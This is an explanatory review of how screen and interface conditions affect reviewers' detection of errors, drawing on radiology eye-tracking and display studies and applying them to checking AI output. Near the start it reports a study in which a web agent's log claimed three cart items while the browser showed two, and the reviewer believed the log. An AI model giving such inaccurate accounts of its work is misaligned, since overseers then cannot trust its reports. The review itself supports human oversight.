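# How display and interface conditions limit human reviewers' ability to catch AI errors

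## How reviewers miss errors and how misses are measured

Organisations and individuals that use AI systems often have a person check the output before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may read a drafted report, inspect a generated picture, or follow the steps of an agent, a program in which an AI model carries out a task by clicking, typing and running code. Nearly all of this checking happens on a screen, and reviewers can catch only the errors that are displayed and that they notice. The size of the text, the amount of material in view, the wording of a summary and the placement of a highlight can therefore all change how many errors they miss. Most of the careful measurement comes from radiology, where *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* dates the first study of eye position to 1963. Studies of people checking AI agents are recent and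 small.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched people order a pizza through a web-browsing agent. One participant added two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, the browser showed two, and the participant read the log and believed it. The participant may never have looked at the cart in the browser, may have glanced at it without counting, or may have seen two items and trusted the log anyway, and each of these problems would need a different design fix.

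### What the eye takes in

Human vision is sharp only in a small area around the point of gaze and gets coarser towards the edges. People make up for this by moving their eyes about four times a second. The pauses are called fixations, and the jumps between them are called saccades, during which the eye takes in no visual information (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2016, *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*). So even a reviewer who feels that the whole screen is in view sees only a small part of it sharply at a time.

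How large a thing looks depends on its physical size and its distance from the eye. The visual angle combines the two:

visual angle = 2 · arctan(size / (2 · distance))

The visual angle a target spans depends on its pixel count, the monitor and the viewing distance. A button 1 cm wide spans 0.95 degrees at a distance of 60 cm, and about half that at 120 cm. In *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, Williams and Drew (2017) had students search chest CT scans for nodules, the small round spots that can be early lung cancer. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections that the reader scrolls through. Each scan was 1,024 pixels wide and spanned about 25 degrees from 64 cm away, so a nodule of 18 to 26 pixels spanned roughly 0.45 to 0.65 degrees. The same pixels would have spanned a smaller angle on a smaller monitor at the same distance.

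*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes crowding and attention as two limits, besides sharpness, on what a person can perceive in a single fixation. Crowding occurs when a person can't recognise an object because other objects surround it. Someone who can read a lone letter some way from the point of gaze may fail to read a letter of the same size with a neighbour on each side. Nearly every character in a table or a block of code has neighbours. To illustrate the limit on attention, Wu and Wolfe ask the reader to stare at the centre of a clock face on which one number is out of sequence. Every number is legible from there, but a fixation of a quarter to a third of a second may be too short to find the wrong one.

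Together these limits define the useful field of view, the area around the point of gaze in which a person can notice a given target without moving their eyes. In *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, Van De Luecht and Reed (2021) put it at 5 degrees for nodules in chest radiographs, which are single flat X-ray images, and 2.7 degrees for nodules in CT. They suggest that the field is narrower in CT because a nodule appears only briefly as the reader scrolls.

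The circles differ more in area than in radius, because area grows with the square of the radius. On a 24-inch monitor (about 53 by 30 cm) viewed from 60 cm, a circle with a radius of 5 degrees covers a little over 5% of the screen, and one with a radius of 2.7 degrees covers 1.6%. Even if the circles never overlapped, the reviewer would need about 18 fixations (roughly 5 seconds) to cover the screen with the larger circle and about 63 (roughly 16 seconds) with the smaller one.

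These figures are somewhat doubtful. Van De Luecht and Reed give the 5 degrees as a radius, while Williams and Drew, in their 2017 experiment, cite it as a diameter, which would make the area a quarter of the size. Wu and Wolfe report two older studies of chest films that do not quite agree either. One found nodule detection most effective within a radius of 3.5 degrees, and the other found that the detection rate fell by half when the nodule lay 5 degrees from the point of gaze.

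Part of the disagreement over the size of the useful field of view comes from real differences between targets. Lago, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of the useful field of view for single slices*, asked observers to hold their gaze on one point while an image flashed up. The fields they measured ranged from 9 to 12 degrees for targets in liver CT down to 2.5 to 5 degrees for clusters of calcium specks in breast images. In lung CT, Ebner, Tall and colleagues (2017), in *Variations in the functional visual field for detection of lung nodules*, found that radiologists noticed fewer nodules away from the point of gaze when the nodules were smaller or farther from that point. Most also noticed fewer when the surrounding lung was more cluttered, and results varied substantially between radiologists. A single field size is therefore unlikely to hold for AI errors as different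 as a misplaced decimal point, a sixth finger in a generated picture and a wrong date in an agent's log.

Coverage is the share of the material that has passed through the reviewer's useful field of view. In the 2017 experiment, Williams and Drew computed it by drawing a circle of 2.5 degrees around every recorded gaze position and counting the lung pixels inside. A larger circle would have produced higher coverage from the same eye movements, so Wu and Wolfe trusted comparisons between conditions more than absolute percentages. Full coverage is not always the goal, because experts learn which parts of an image they can skip.

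Reviewers cannot reliably report where they have looked, so a reviewer's sincere claim to have checked the whole page is weak evidence that they did. In an experiment described by Wu and Wolfe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. Their answers were no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked.

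### Four ways to miss an error

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest radiographs for nodules and sorted the misses into three types by gaze. In a search error, the clinician never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, the clinician looks at it only briefly. In a decision error, the clinician looks at it for a long time or repeatedly but still doesn't report it. Wu and Wolfe put the shares at about 30%, 25% and 45% respectively, so clinicians had looked at or very near the nodule in about 70% of misses.

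The borders between these categories are partly a matter of choice. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give the original cut-offs as a gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, and 600 milliseconds to separate recognition errors from decision errors. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts the time limit at about half a second, while Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, put it at one second. Williams and Drew also describe an analysis of thousands of laboratory searches in which the best-fitting limit was about a quarter of the usual value. There was little evidence in that analysis of a real break between recognition and decision errors. The data better fitted a gradual process in which evidence builds up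 while the eyes rest on an item, until there is enough to report it or the eyes move away.

Whether a reviewer is judged to have looked at a missed error depends on the field of view assumed around each fixation. An illustration in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* shows three fixations near a missed nodule. With a small assumed field of view, the miss counts as a search error, meaning the reviewer did not look at the nodule, and with a large one it counts as a recognition or decision error.

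The share of each error type also varies with the material. *Analyzing the Sources of Error in Visual Search of Whole Slide Images* reports that ten pathologists searching 60 lymph node slides missed 46% of the cancers on average, and that 67.5% of those misses were search errors. The slide images were far too large to read at full detail on one screen. But Van De Luecht and Reed report that readers of chest radiographs rarely missed a nodule because they hadn't looked at it. Wolfe sees signs that search errors also make up a larger share of misses in stacks of CT slices. The 30/25/45 split comes from nodules on chest films, so it can't be used to predict the split for long documents or agent logs.

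In an extreme example of recognition error, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a chest CT scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules. Twenty of them did not notice the gorilla, though their eyes had rested on it for 329 milliseconds on average. Wu and Wolfe fairly point out that gorillas do not occur in lungs and radiologists have no reason to watch for them. But people also overlook things they are supposed to be watching for. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, group such cases as "Looked But Failed To See" errors and include typos among them. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, respond that the label covers six different failures that researchers could distinguish by experiment.

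All three of Kundel's categories rest on the assumption that the target was visible. This was true of a flat X-ray, but when content is scrolled, folded or summarised, the most basic miss is one in which the error never appeared on the reviewer's screen. Williams and Drew make this point about CT in their 2019 review. Under the old scheme, a reader who never opens the slice containing the nodule and a reader who opens it but looks elsewhere both commit a "search error", though for quite different reasons. This kind of miss can also happen when an agent controls what is displayed. In another task that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues set, the agent had to collect recipes from a website, and in most of the failed runs it did not scroll down to a relevant section whose heading was already in view. A reviewer who followed only what the agent had displayed could not have seen the missing recipes.

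A display can cause all four kinds of miss, though not equally. When an error never reaches the screen, the miss is due entirely to the display or how the reviewer used it, and examining the visible part more skillfully or carefully won't help. Search errors depend on how much material is in view and what draws the eye elsewhere. Recognition errors depend on visual angle, contrast and crowding. For example, a reviewer can look directly at a wrong digit in small type within a dense table and not notice it.

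Decision errors depend most on what the reviewer knows and believes, and less on the display, though the display can still supply bad evidence. Wolfe's example is colour scales that make smoothly varying data look like objects with edges. The false count in the pizza log was a similar case in text.

### Catch rate, false alarms and discrimination

Researchers have to count errors to find out whether a display makes reviewers miss things, because asking reviewers whether they like the display or can work with it is a poor way to tell. Wolfe describes a pilot study in which radiologists judged head CT images made with less and less radiation. Their ratings of image quality fell steadily, but their detection of strokes held up before dropping more abruptly, so they performed well on images they had called unacceptable.

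The basic measure is the catch rate, the share of the errors present that a reviewer reports. Medical studies call it sensitivity, and psychologists call it the hit rate. A reviewer who flags every item has a catch rate of 100%, so the catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer reports as faulty.

Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such data, combines the two. Imagine that every item produces some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Sound items produce less on average and faulty items more, with bell-shaped spreads that overlap. The distance between the centres of the two bells, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The criterion is the amount of suspicion at which the reviewer decides to report. With bells of equal width, both follow from the two rates:

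d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A positive c describes a reviewer who is reluctant to report, and a negative c describes one who reports readily. Consider two reviewers:

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
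| Reviewer A | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Reviewer B | 90% | 20% | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 | −0.22 |

Reviewer B catches more errors than Reviewer A because B reports items on less evidence, but B is no better at telling faulty items from sound ones. If each reviews 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty, A catches 40 and raises 95 false alarms, while B catches 45 and raises 190. B's five extra catches come with 95 extra false alarms. That trade-off may be excellent if a missed error is a wrong drug dose, but terrible if every alarm takes an hour to investigate. A manager could probably have achieved the same result by telling A to be less cautious about reporting, without changing the interface. A new display that moves people from A's figures to B's has made them more willing to report errors without improving their ability to detect them.

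People's apparent failure to see something can also come partly from a strict criterion, meaning a high bar for saying "yes". *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that participants who answered "no" when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual still did better than chance when they had to choose between possible answers about the unexpected object's location or colour.

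To separate the two properties fully, researchers measure the whole range of trade-offs open to a reviewer. They ask for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no, as Ebner and colleagues did with a scale from 0 to 5, and then treat each rating in turn as the cut-off for a report. Each cut-off gives a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, and plotting the first against the second produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A and B are on the same curve, which also includes catch rates of 68% at 5% false alarms and 42% at 1%.

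The area under the curve is the probability that a reviewer finds a randomly chosen faulty item more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. For A and B the area is 0.93. In the chest radiograph studies that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.93.

Real data fit this scheme imperfectly. The ten pathologists raised no false alarms on their 15 healthy slides, and because z(0) is minus infinity, d′ cannot be calculated without a statistical correction. A CT scan has no fixed number of places where a false alarm could occur, so Williams and Drew counted false alarms per scan in their 2017 experiment. A long AI-written report presents the same problem unless the researcher first divides it into sentences or claims.

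Wu and Wolfe describe radiologists who, after seeing mammograms for a quarter of a second, could tell abnormal from normal ones at better than chance but could not mark where the abnormality was. A reviewer who rejects an AI's answer without finding the mistake is in much the same position, and researchers have to decide in advance whether to count that as a catch.

Every report of results should state the proportion of faulty items. Wolfe notes that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a reader with A's hit and false-alarm rates would catch about three of them and raise about 100 false alarms. The same reader would look far more useful in an experiment where half the items were faulty.

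### Display conditions and the other causes of misses

Display conditions are the properties of the screen and interface that determine what a reviewer sees, at what size, in what order and with what marks. They include resolution, zoom, layout, highlighting and whether the reviewer sees a full log or a summary. The term excludes fatigue, lack of expertise and lack of time, although these cause misses that look identical in a table of results.

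The effects of fatigue are well documented. Williams and Drew's 2019 review cites findings that disagreements over radiologists' readings become more frequent in the last hours of a long working day, and that people are less accurate after a session of reading CT scans. Something similar may happen when people check AI output. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on and who overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. If every participant in a study tries the old interface first and the new one second, they will be more tired when they use the new one, which can make it look worse than it is.

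Expertise changes eye movements. Van der Gijp and colleagues found that novices generally took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as experts to view an image and reached the abnormality later. The relationship between expertise and image coverage was inconsistent. Experts covered less of the image in two studies of chest radiographs, while higher coverage went with better performance in two studies of chest CT. An experimenter who assigns experienced staff to one display and newcomers to another therefore can't separate the effect of the display from that of expertise.

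The effect of time is harder to separate from that of the display, because a display can slow reviewers down. A clumsy layout may not reduce accuracy when reviewers can take as long as they like, but may reduce it a good deal when they have 30 seconds. A study must therefore either set a fixed time limit or record time spent along with the catch rate. Studies should also account for what reviewers expect to find. Van De Luecht and Reed found no direct effect on accuracy when readers expected many nodules, but those readers took longer to decide.

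Catch rates are hard to compare across studies because the studies differ in more than the type of image. In Van De Luecht and Reed's review, catch rates ranged from 29% to 90% in the radiograph studies and from 12% to 74% in the CT studies. Van De Luecht and Reed suspect that the CT rates were lower because those studies used smaller nodules, not because richer images make readers worse. Williams and Drew reported in a 2019 review that when researchers compared flat and stacked images directly, readers were usually more accurate with the stacks.

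An experiment can isolate the effect of one condition by changing it and holding the others constant. Williams and Drew's 2017 experiment did this for interruptions. Participants without medical training all searched the same 20 lung scans. Arithmetic problems interrupted one group on half of the scans and an equally large group on the other half, so differences in scan difficulty could not favour either condition. The interruptions added 14 seconds (8%) to the search time per scan, but participants missed about as many nodules with interruptions (1.82 per scan) as without (1.89). After an interruption, they resumed in the quarter of the lung they had just left only 23% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

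Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three designs for summarising an agent's work but, as they acknowledge, used a different set of questions for each. A design that seemed to help reviewers find errors may therefore only have been paired with errors that were easier to find.

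## Resolution, brightness and screen size

Two screens usually differ in several respects, so when reviewers catch more errors on one of them, the cause is seldom obvious. Pixel count is the number of dots that a screen can light separately. A common office monitor has 1,920 columns and 1,080 rows of pixels, or about 2 megapixels. Pixel pitch is the distance between the centres of adjacent pixels. Luminance is the amount of light that a surface sends towards the viewer, measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Contrast ratio is the luminance of a screen's brightest white divided by that of its darkest black. The physical size of an image is its width and height in centimetres, and an image may fill the screen or only part of it.

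Changing a display's resolution, brightness or size without changing the others takes some care. A large television and a phone can have the same pixel count, with the television's pixels ten times as far apart. Dimming the backlight lowers the luminance but, in a dark room, barely changes the contrast ratio. Size is harder to isolate, because an image's width is the number of pixels across it multiplied by the pitch, the distance between pixels. To enlarge a picture on the same screen, software has to spread it over more pixels, and it fills the new ones by blending the values of their neighbours. This interpolation adds size without adding detail, and researchers use it to study the two separately.

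### How small a pixel the eye can use

For a screen viewed from about 60 cm, *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* recommends a pitch of 0.200 to 0.210 mm. The reasoning starts from the finest stripes that a person can make out at that distance, which the review puts at 2.5 cycles per millimetre. A cycle is one dark stripe and one light one, and the screen needs at least one pixel for each:

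pitch = 1 / (2 × 2.5 per mm) = 0.2 mm

If a screen's pixels are much larger than the smallest detail the eye can resolve at the viewing distance, the screen cannot show detail that the viewer could have used, and the viewer may start to notice the pixels themselves. If the pixels are much smaller, the viewer has to lean in to see the extra detail.

The limit is less strict than the formula suggests. At 60 cm, 2.5 cycles per millimetre is about 26 cycles per degree of visual angle. Toomey, Ryan and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Retinal Image Size and Spatial Resolution*, give around 50 cycles per degree for high-contrast material at the centre of gaze, which would justify a pixel pitch of about 0.1 mm. Black text on a white page has high contrast, but many of the shadows radiologists look for are faint, so text may benefit from a finer pitch than radiographs do.

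Pixel pitch does not indicate whether the content is large enough to read. Suppose an AI agent saves a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide, with letters 12 pixels tall, and a reviewer opens it at full width on a monitor or on a phone held upright. The usual standard for normal eyesight is being able to read letters 5 arcminutes tall (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree).

| | Monitor | Phone |
|---|---|---|
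| Width of the screenshot as displayed | 60 cm | 6.5 cm |
| Viewing distance | 60 cm | 30 cm |
| Height of a 12-pixel letter | 3.75 mm | 0.41 mm |
| Visual angle of the letter | 21 arcminutes | 4.7 arcminutes |

On the phone, the letters fall just below the 5-arcminute limit of normal acuity. Holding it at half the distance makes up for only a small part of the shrinkage, since the screenshot is about one-ninth as wide. Even this comparison overstates the phone's legibility. If 12 pixels is the font size, most lower-case letters are only about half that tall, and the 5-arcminute limit is for letters that a person can barely identify with good contrast and plenty of space around them. Turning the phone on its side would widen a screenshot of ordinary proportions to about 11.6 cm, but its letters would still be only about 8 arcminutes tall.

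The phone in this example could easily have a finer pixel pitch than the monitor. One of the phones reviewed in *Usability of Mobile Solutions Intended for Diagnostic Images* (Kufel, Bargieł and colleagues, 2022) had 1,920 by 1,080 pixels on a 5.5-inch screen, a pitch of roughly 0.06 mm. The 60 cm monitor has the same pixel count and a pitch of 0.31 mm, well above the recommended value, but the screenshot is still much easier to read on it. The phone, held upright, also has only 1,080 pixels across, so each 12-pixel letter shrinks to fewer than seven pixels.

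Extra pixels can make a screenshot harder to read. If the reviewer switches to a monitor of the same width with 3,840 columns of pixels, and the software shows each image pixel on one screen pixel, the screenshot fills only half the screen's width and its letters shrink to under 11 arcminutes.

### More pixels

Most comparisons of monitors with different pixel counts have found no significant difference in accuracy. In *Evaluation of the different resolution of grayscale display over the detection efficiency*, radiologists of three ranks looked for lung nodules on medical monitors of 2, 3 and 5 megapixels. The areas under the ROC curve, in that order, were 0.774, 0.784 and 0.816 for experienced radiologists; 0.754, 0.764 and 0.768 for instructors; and 0.695, 0.754 and 0.774 for teaching assistants. None of the differences between monitors was significant, and the study concludes that the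 three performed equivalently.

That conclusion is too strong, because the area rises at every step in every group. Three numbers can be ordered in six ways, so if the monitors made no difference and the groups' results were independent, all three groups would show this rising order by chance about once in 216 times. The groups may well have read the same radiographs, which would make the coincidence more likely, but the pattern is still poor evidence that the monitors perform equally.

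A non-significant result means only that chance could plausibly have produced the difference, and in a small study chance can produce a large one. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 errors on one screen and 35 of 50 on another, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +27, assuming the readings are independent. This result doesn't establish that the screens are equal, because reviewers might do slightly better on the second screen or might miss an additional 27% or so of all errors on it.

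Krupinski (2017), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Visual Search Efficiency*, compared one 8-megapixel monitor with a pair of 5-megapixel monitors. Six radiologists read 60 mammography cases on each arrangement, and accuracy did not differ significantly. Reading a case took about 10% less time on the single monitor (62 seconds against 69). In the 15 cases for which Krupinski tracked their eyes, the radiologists made fewer fixations on the single monitor (134 against 154) and moved their gaze between images less often (6.8 times against 8.2). They spent about the same time looking at the lesions and zoomed about as often on both arrangements.

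The faster arrangement had fewer pixels in total, so resolution cannot explain its advantage, but putting everything on one surface may. If the time for each case had been fixed, those seven seconds might have led to misses, though Krupinski did not test that.

*The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* (Caglar and Serin, 2026) cites a mammography comparison that found no significant difference in performance between 3-megapixel medical monitors and 1-megapixel standard ones. It also cites reports that 12-megapixel monitors cut reading time by 6 to 7 seconds compared with 6-megapixel ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *Brightness not density wins monitor accolades* describes research at two American institutions that found little or no difference between 1 and 5 megapixels when readers looked for neck fractures. A fracture line is usually easier to see than a small nodule behind a rib, so this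 result may not extend to fainter targets.

Caglar and Serin's own experiment, which their university funded, gives the clearest sign that an ordinary office monitor can reduce accuracy. Five emergency doctors each read 150 X-ray, CT and MRI images on three monitors in a lit emergency department. They could zoom and adjust the contrast, and they had no time limit. The order of the monitors was balanced, so the office monitor came first, second and third equally often.

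| Monitor | Pixels | Maximum luminance | Price | Wrong diagnoses in 750 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1,920 × 1,080 | 250 cd/m² | $90 | 76 (10.1%) |
| Better consumer model | 2,560 × 1,440 | 300 cd/m² | $268 | 30 (4.0%) |
| Medical | 1,536 × 2,048 | 1,200 cd/m² | $1,500 | 24 (3.2%) |

The error counts in the table are totals across the five doctors. Caglar and Serin emphasized a much smaller figure, based on a majority vote among the doctors for each image. The majority was correct for 98.7% of images on the office monitor and 100% on the other two, so they concluded that a better monitor would yield one more correct diagnosis in every 77 images. A majority vote hides most individual mistakes, because two of the five doctors can be wrong without changing the result. In an emergency department, a single doctor usually reads the image. Based on these figures, the better consumer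 monitor would prevent about one error in every 16 readings by that doctor.

Some doubts remain about the cause. Each monitor stood in its own part of the room, and nobody measured glare, so a badly placed lamp could have affected one monitor more than the others. The doctors also knew which monitor they were using. The results show only whether each diagnosis was right, not whether each error was a miss or a false alarm.

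### Brightness, contrast and room light

The emergency department comparison covered only three monitors, but it suggests that brightness was not the main cause of the doctors' errors, at least for emergency cases of that kind. The medical monitor was four times as bright as the better consumer model, and its maker had calibrated it for medical images, yet the doctors made nearly as few errors on the consumer model. The large gap in errors was between the two consumer monitors, which had almost the same luminance and the same stated contrast ratio of 1,000 to 1, and differed mainly in pixel count.

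A bright screen has an advantage in a bright room because reflected room light adds the same luminance to black and white. The department's lighting was about 500 lux. If a screen scatters back 1% of that light evenly, it gains about 1.6 cd/m² everywhere. The office monitor's black rises from 0.25 to about 1.85 cd/m², and its contrast ratio falls from 1,000 to 1 to about 137 to 1. The medical monitor's ratio falls from 1,400 to 1 to about 490 to 1. Most of the contrast loss is in the dark shades, where the reflected light hides small differences.

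*Development of a randomised contrast detail digital phantom for observer detectability study* reports the same effect in people looking for faint discs in an artificial test image. Participants found nearly all discs of 1.4 mm or more, but did worse as the discs got smaller. Brighter room light reduced detection, and the reduction was larger on an 80 cd/m² screen than on a 120 cd/m² screen. Both screens were dim by present standards, so the size of the effect may differ on current monitors.

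Black text on white has more than enough contrast even at 137 to 1. A reviewer in a sunny office is more likely to miss pale grey text, a thin line in a chart or a fault in the dark part of a generated picture. Making an already adequate screen brighter may not help. AuntMinnieEurope's *LED displays offer comfort without hindering performance* describes a 2012 conference talk in which Korean researchers reported that readers of chest X-rays did as well on dimmer LED-lit monitors as on brighter ones with an older kind of backlight.

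An uncalibrated monitor, however bright, may show two neighbouring shades of grey as almost identical while exaggerating the difference between two others. The medical standard for greyscale display fixes the luminance for each image value, so that an image looks the same on every calibrated monitor. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that studies have found better performance with this calibration than without it.

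There is less evidence on colour. The same review describes one experiment in which six pathologists judged 250 areas of breast tissue, half of them malignant, on a single monitor with and without colour calibration. The area under the ROC curve was 0.857 with calibration and 0.849 without (p = 0.41). The pathologists were significantly faster with calibration, taking 4.9 seconds per image rather than 6.3. As with Krupinski's mammograms, the display had a clearer effect on speed than on accuracy.

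### Larger and smaller images

Enlarging an image increases the visual angle of each detail but pushes more of the picture outside the useful field of view. Which effect matters more depends on the target and on how the reader moves through the material.

Toomey and colleagues separated the effects of image size and detail by showing chest radiographs in three versions, viewed from about 70 cm. The full version had 1,500 by 1,500 pixels and spanned about 25 degrees of visual angle. The small version had 300 by 300 pixels and spanned 5 degrees, so the whole chest fell within central vision. For the third version, they used interpolation to enlarge the small image to 25 degrees, making it as large as the full version without adding detail. Eighteen experienced radiologists read 30 radiographs in two or all three versions.

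Shrinking the chest radiograph to fit central vision did not help. The area under the ROC curve was 0.66 for the small version and 0.75 for the enlarged one, although both contained the same information. That difference was significant only when the statistical model treated the 30 radiographs as the entire set of interest. When the model also allowed for the chance that another 30 radiographs would have given different results, no difference between any of the versions was significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that small images reduce accuracy.

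The loss of detail made no measurable difference, even though the 300-pixel versions kept only one pixel in 25. *Spatial resolution and chest nodule detection* (2010) compares how 12 radiologists read the full and enlarged versions, and also reports no significant difference. The nodules were simulated, and presumably large enough to survive the blurring. A reviewer looking for a wrong digit in a screenshot would miss it after the same reduction, because a 12-pixel character would shrink to little more than two pixels.

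Other experiments found that enlarging an image can make faint details harder to see. Fujita, Kuwahata and colleagues (2016), in *Investigation of optimal display size for viewing T1‐weighted MR images*, used an artificial image containing 100 faint discs of different sizes and contrasts against noise matched to brain MRI. Ten observers picked out the smallest discs they could see when the image was 10, 16 or 30 cm wide. They did worst at 30 cm, with an average score of 345, compared with 306 at 10 cm and 310 at 16 cm (lower is better).

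A plausible reason is that the eye is more sensitive to patterns of some sizes than others. Fujita and colleagues cite a technical standard that puts peak sensitivity at about 0.5 cycles per millimetre, which corresponds to a bar 1 mm wide. The smallest discs in their image were 4 pixels across, or 0.8 mm in the 10 cm version, 1.3 mm in the 16 cm version and 2.3 mm in the 30 cm version. Enlarging the image made these discs wider than the optimal 1 mm and also enlarged the noise. Fujita and colleagues give a viewing distance of 60 cm but say they did not restrict it, so some observers may have moved closer or farther away.

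Most readers do best when text and images are shown neither too small nor too large. Text below the acuity limit is unreadable, and a faint, broad patch can become harder to notice when it is spread over more of the screen.

### The head CT experiment

*Image size influences visual search and perception of hemorrhages*, by Venjakob, Marnitz and colleagues, is the most detailed study of image size. Twenty-one radiologists looked for bleeding in 20 head CT scans, each with 25 to 32 slices. The scans were all originally healthy, but the researchers pasted 18 subtle haemorrhages from other patients' scans into ten of them. Three other radiologists checked the results and did not notice the insertions.

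Each radiologist read ten scans at 14 by 14 cm and the other ten at 28 by 28 cm, and the scans shown at each size varied between radiologists. The larger images were interpolated from the smaller ones, so they contained no extra detail. The radiologists could scroll back and forth for as long as they liked, but they could not zoom. A chin rest kept their eyes 64 cm from the screen so that they could not make a small image appear larger by leaning forward.

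| | 14 cm images | 28 cm images | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (median) | 0.69 | 0.68 | no |
| False alarms per reader | 3.57 | 2.10 | yes |
| Haemorrhages missed per reader, of 9 | 0.57 | 0.95 | no |
| Reading time per scan (median) | 52 s | 55 s | no |
| Fixations per scan | 109 | 143 | yes |
| Fixation duration (median) | 379 ms | 304 ms | yes |
| Slices covered by one fixation | 1.34 | 1.05 | yes |

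The overall score, which is similar to the area under the ROC curve but also accounts for where the reader placed each mark, was almost the same for the two sizes. However, readers reported more on the small images. Their catch rate was about 94% on those, against 89% on the large ones, and they raised 70% more false alarms. Venjakob and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion, which is the most natural explanation, though the difference in misses alone could easily be chance. If that difference is real, each additional catch came with about four additional false alarms.

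Venjakob and colleagues suspect that smaller images made readers more willing to report because they felt less sure of what they were seeing. Ten readers preferred the large images, and seven of them gave greater detail as a reason, although the large images showed no more detail. Eight others preferred the small images, mostly for the overview, and three would not choose. Preference did not predict performance at either size.

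The eye-tracking results suggest that the two sizes also led to different kinds of misses. On large images, 12 of the 20 misses were decision errors. On small images, only one of the 12 misses was a decision error, and eight were recognition errors. These counts are small and depend on the one-second cut-off between the two types. Venjakob and colleagues think this cut-off may be too long for scrolled images, because readers correctly reported many haemorrhages after looking at them for less than a second.

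### Slices side by side and slices in a stack

Before digital workstations became common, radiologists often read a CT scan as a sheet of slices laid side by side. Reviewing earlier studies, Venjakob and colleagues report that readers of these tiled slices and of single radiographs did worse with small images of 12 to 15 cm than with 30 cm ones. When readers scrolled through a stack of slices one at a time, they did slightly better with small images, or no worse.

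One proposed explanation for why image size affects tiles and stacks differently is motion. In a still tile, the reader has to find an abnormality by its shape and shade, and shrinking the tile shrinks both the abnormality and the detail around it. In a stack, a haemorrhage or nodule appears abruptly as the slices go by and then vanishes, while blood vessels and other normal structures continue from one slice to the next. The reader can notice this change while holding their gaze nearly still. The eye detects motion best near the centre of gaze, and a smaller image keeps more of each slice there. At a viewing distance of 64 cm, the sides of the 14 cm image were about 6 degrees from its centre, compared with about 12 degrees for the 28 cm image.

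The eye movements fit this account. On the small images, the radiologists made fewer and longer fixations, and each one covered more slices. When they found a haemorrhage, they first looked at it 0.6 seconds after it came into view on the small images, compared with 0.9 seconds on the large ones.

Direct evidence for the contrast between tiles and stacks is less clear than the explanation. Of the studies that Venjakob and colleagues list as finding small images worse, only one, from 1998, appears to have tested tiled CT. The 1992 study concerned chest radiographs, judging by its title, as did a 2009 study by Bessho and colleagues. Fujita and colleagues, who share an author with the 2009 study, cite it as evidence in favour of reduced size. For scrolling, Gur, Klym and colleagues (2006), in *The effect of image display size on observer performance*, reanalysed the readings of eight observers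 who had searched 166 abdominal CT scans for masses at two sizes, one twice the other. Average performance did not differ significantly, but the observers differed from one another more on the enlarged images, and one of them did better with those.

A 2011 study by Yamaguchi and colleagues found a clear advantage for small images in a stack. Their targets were hazy patches in the lung, which are much subtler than bright blood in the brain, and Venjakob and colleagues think this explains the larger effect. None of these studies compared both tiles with stacks and small images with large ones in a single experiment using the same scans and readers, so the motion account remains a good hypothesis supported by eye-movement data.

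In any case, it would not make small text easier to check, because scrolling moves every line together and wrong figures do not flash to set them apart from correct ones.

### Tablets, phones and the meaning of equivalence

Tablets combine a small screen with very fine pixels. *Ruling Out Brain CT Contraindications prior to Intravenous Thrombolysis* (Salazar, Useche and colleagues, 2017) compared a 9.7-inch tablet with a medical workstation for reading stroke patients' scans. The tablet had a pixel pitch of 0.096 mm and a maximum luminance of 500 cd/m², compared with 0.249 mm and 700 cd/m² for the workstation's monitor. Five neuroradiologists and one trainee read 121 scans on both devices, at least five months apart, which gave 726 readings per device. They could zoom and adjust the contrast on either device.

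Salazar and colleagues ran an equivalence test because they knew the weakness of earlier tablet studies, in which researchers had found no significant difference and inferred that the devices were equal. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would accept, and then try to rule out any difference that large. They may claim equivalence if the whole confidence interval (usually 90%) lies inside the margin. A small study produces a wide interval and fails the test, whereas an ordinary significance test would have counted the same interval as "no difference".

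The researchers set the equivalence margin at 10 percentage points and concluded that the workstation and tablet were likely equivalent. But readers classed 47.7% of scans as showing an acute ischaemic lesion (damage from a recent blockage) on the workstation and 42.1% on the tablet, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). The researchers' statistical model estimated the difference at 6.0 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 8.7. The interval excludes zero, so the devices differed. They still counted as equivalent because the interval stays below 10, but they would not have with a margin of 8 points.

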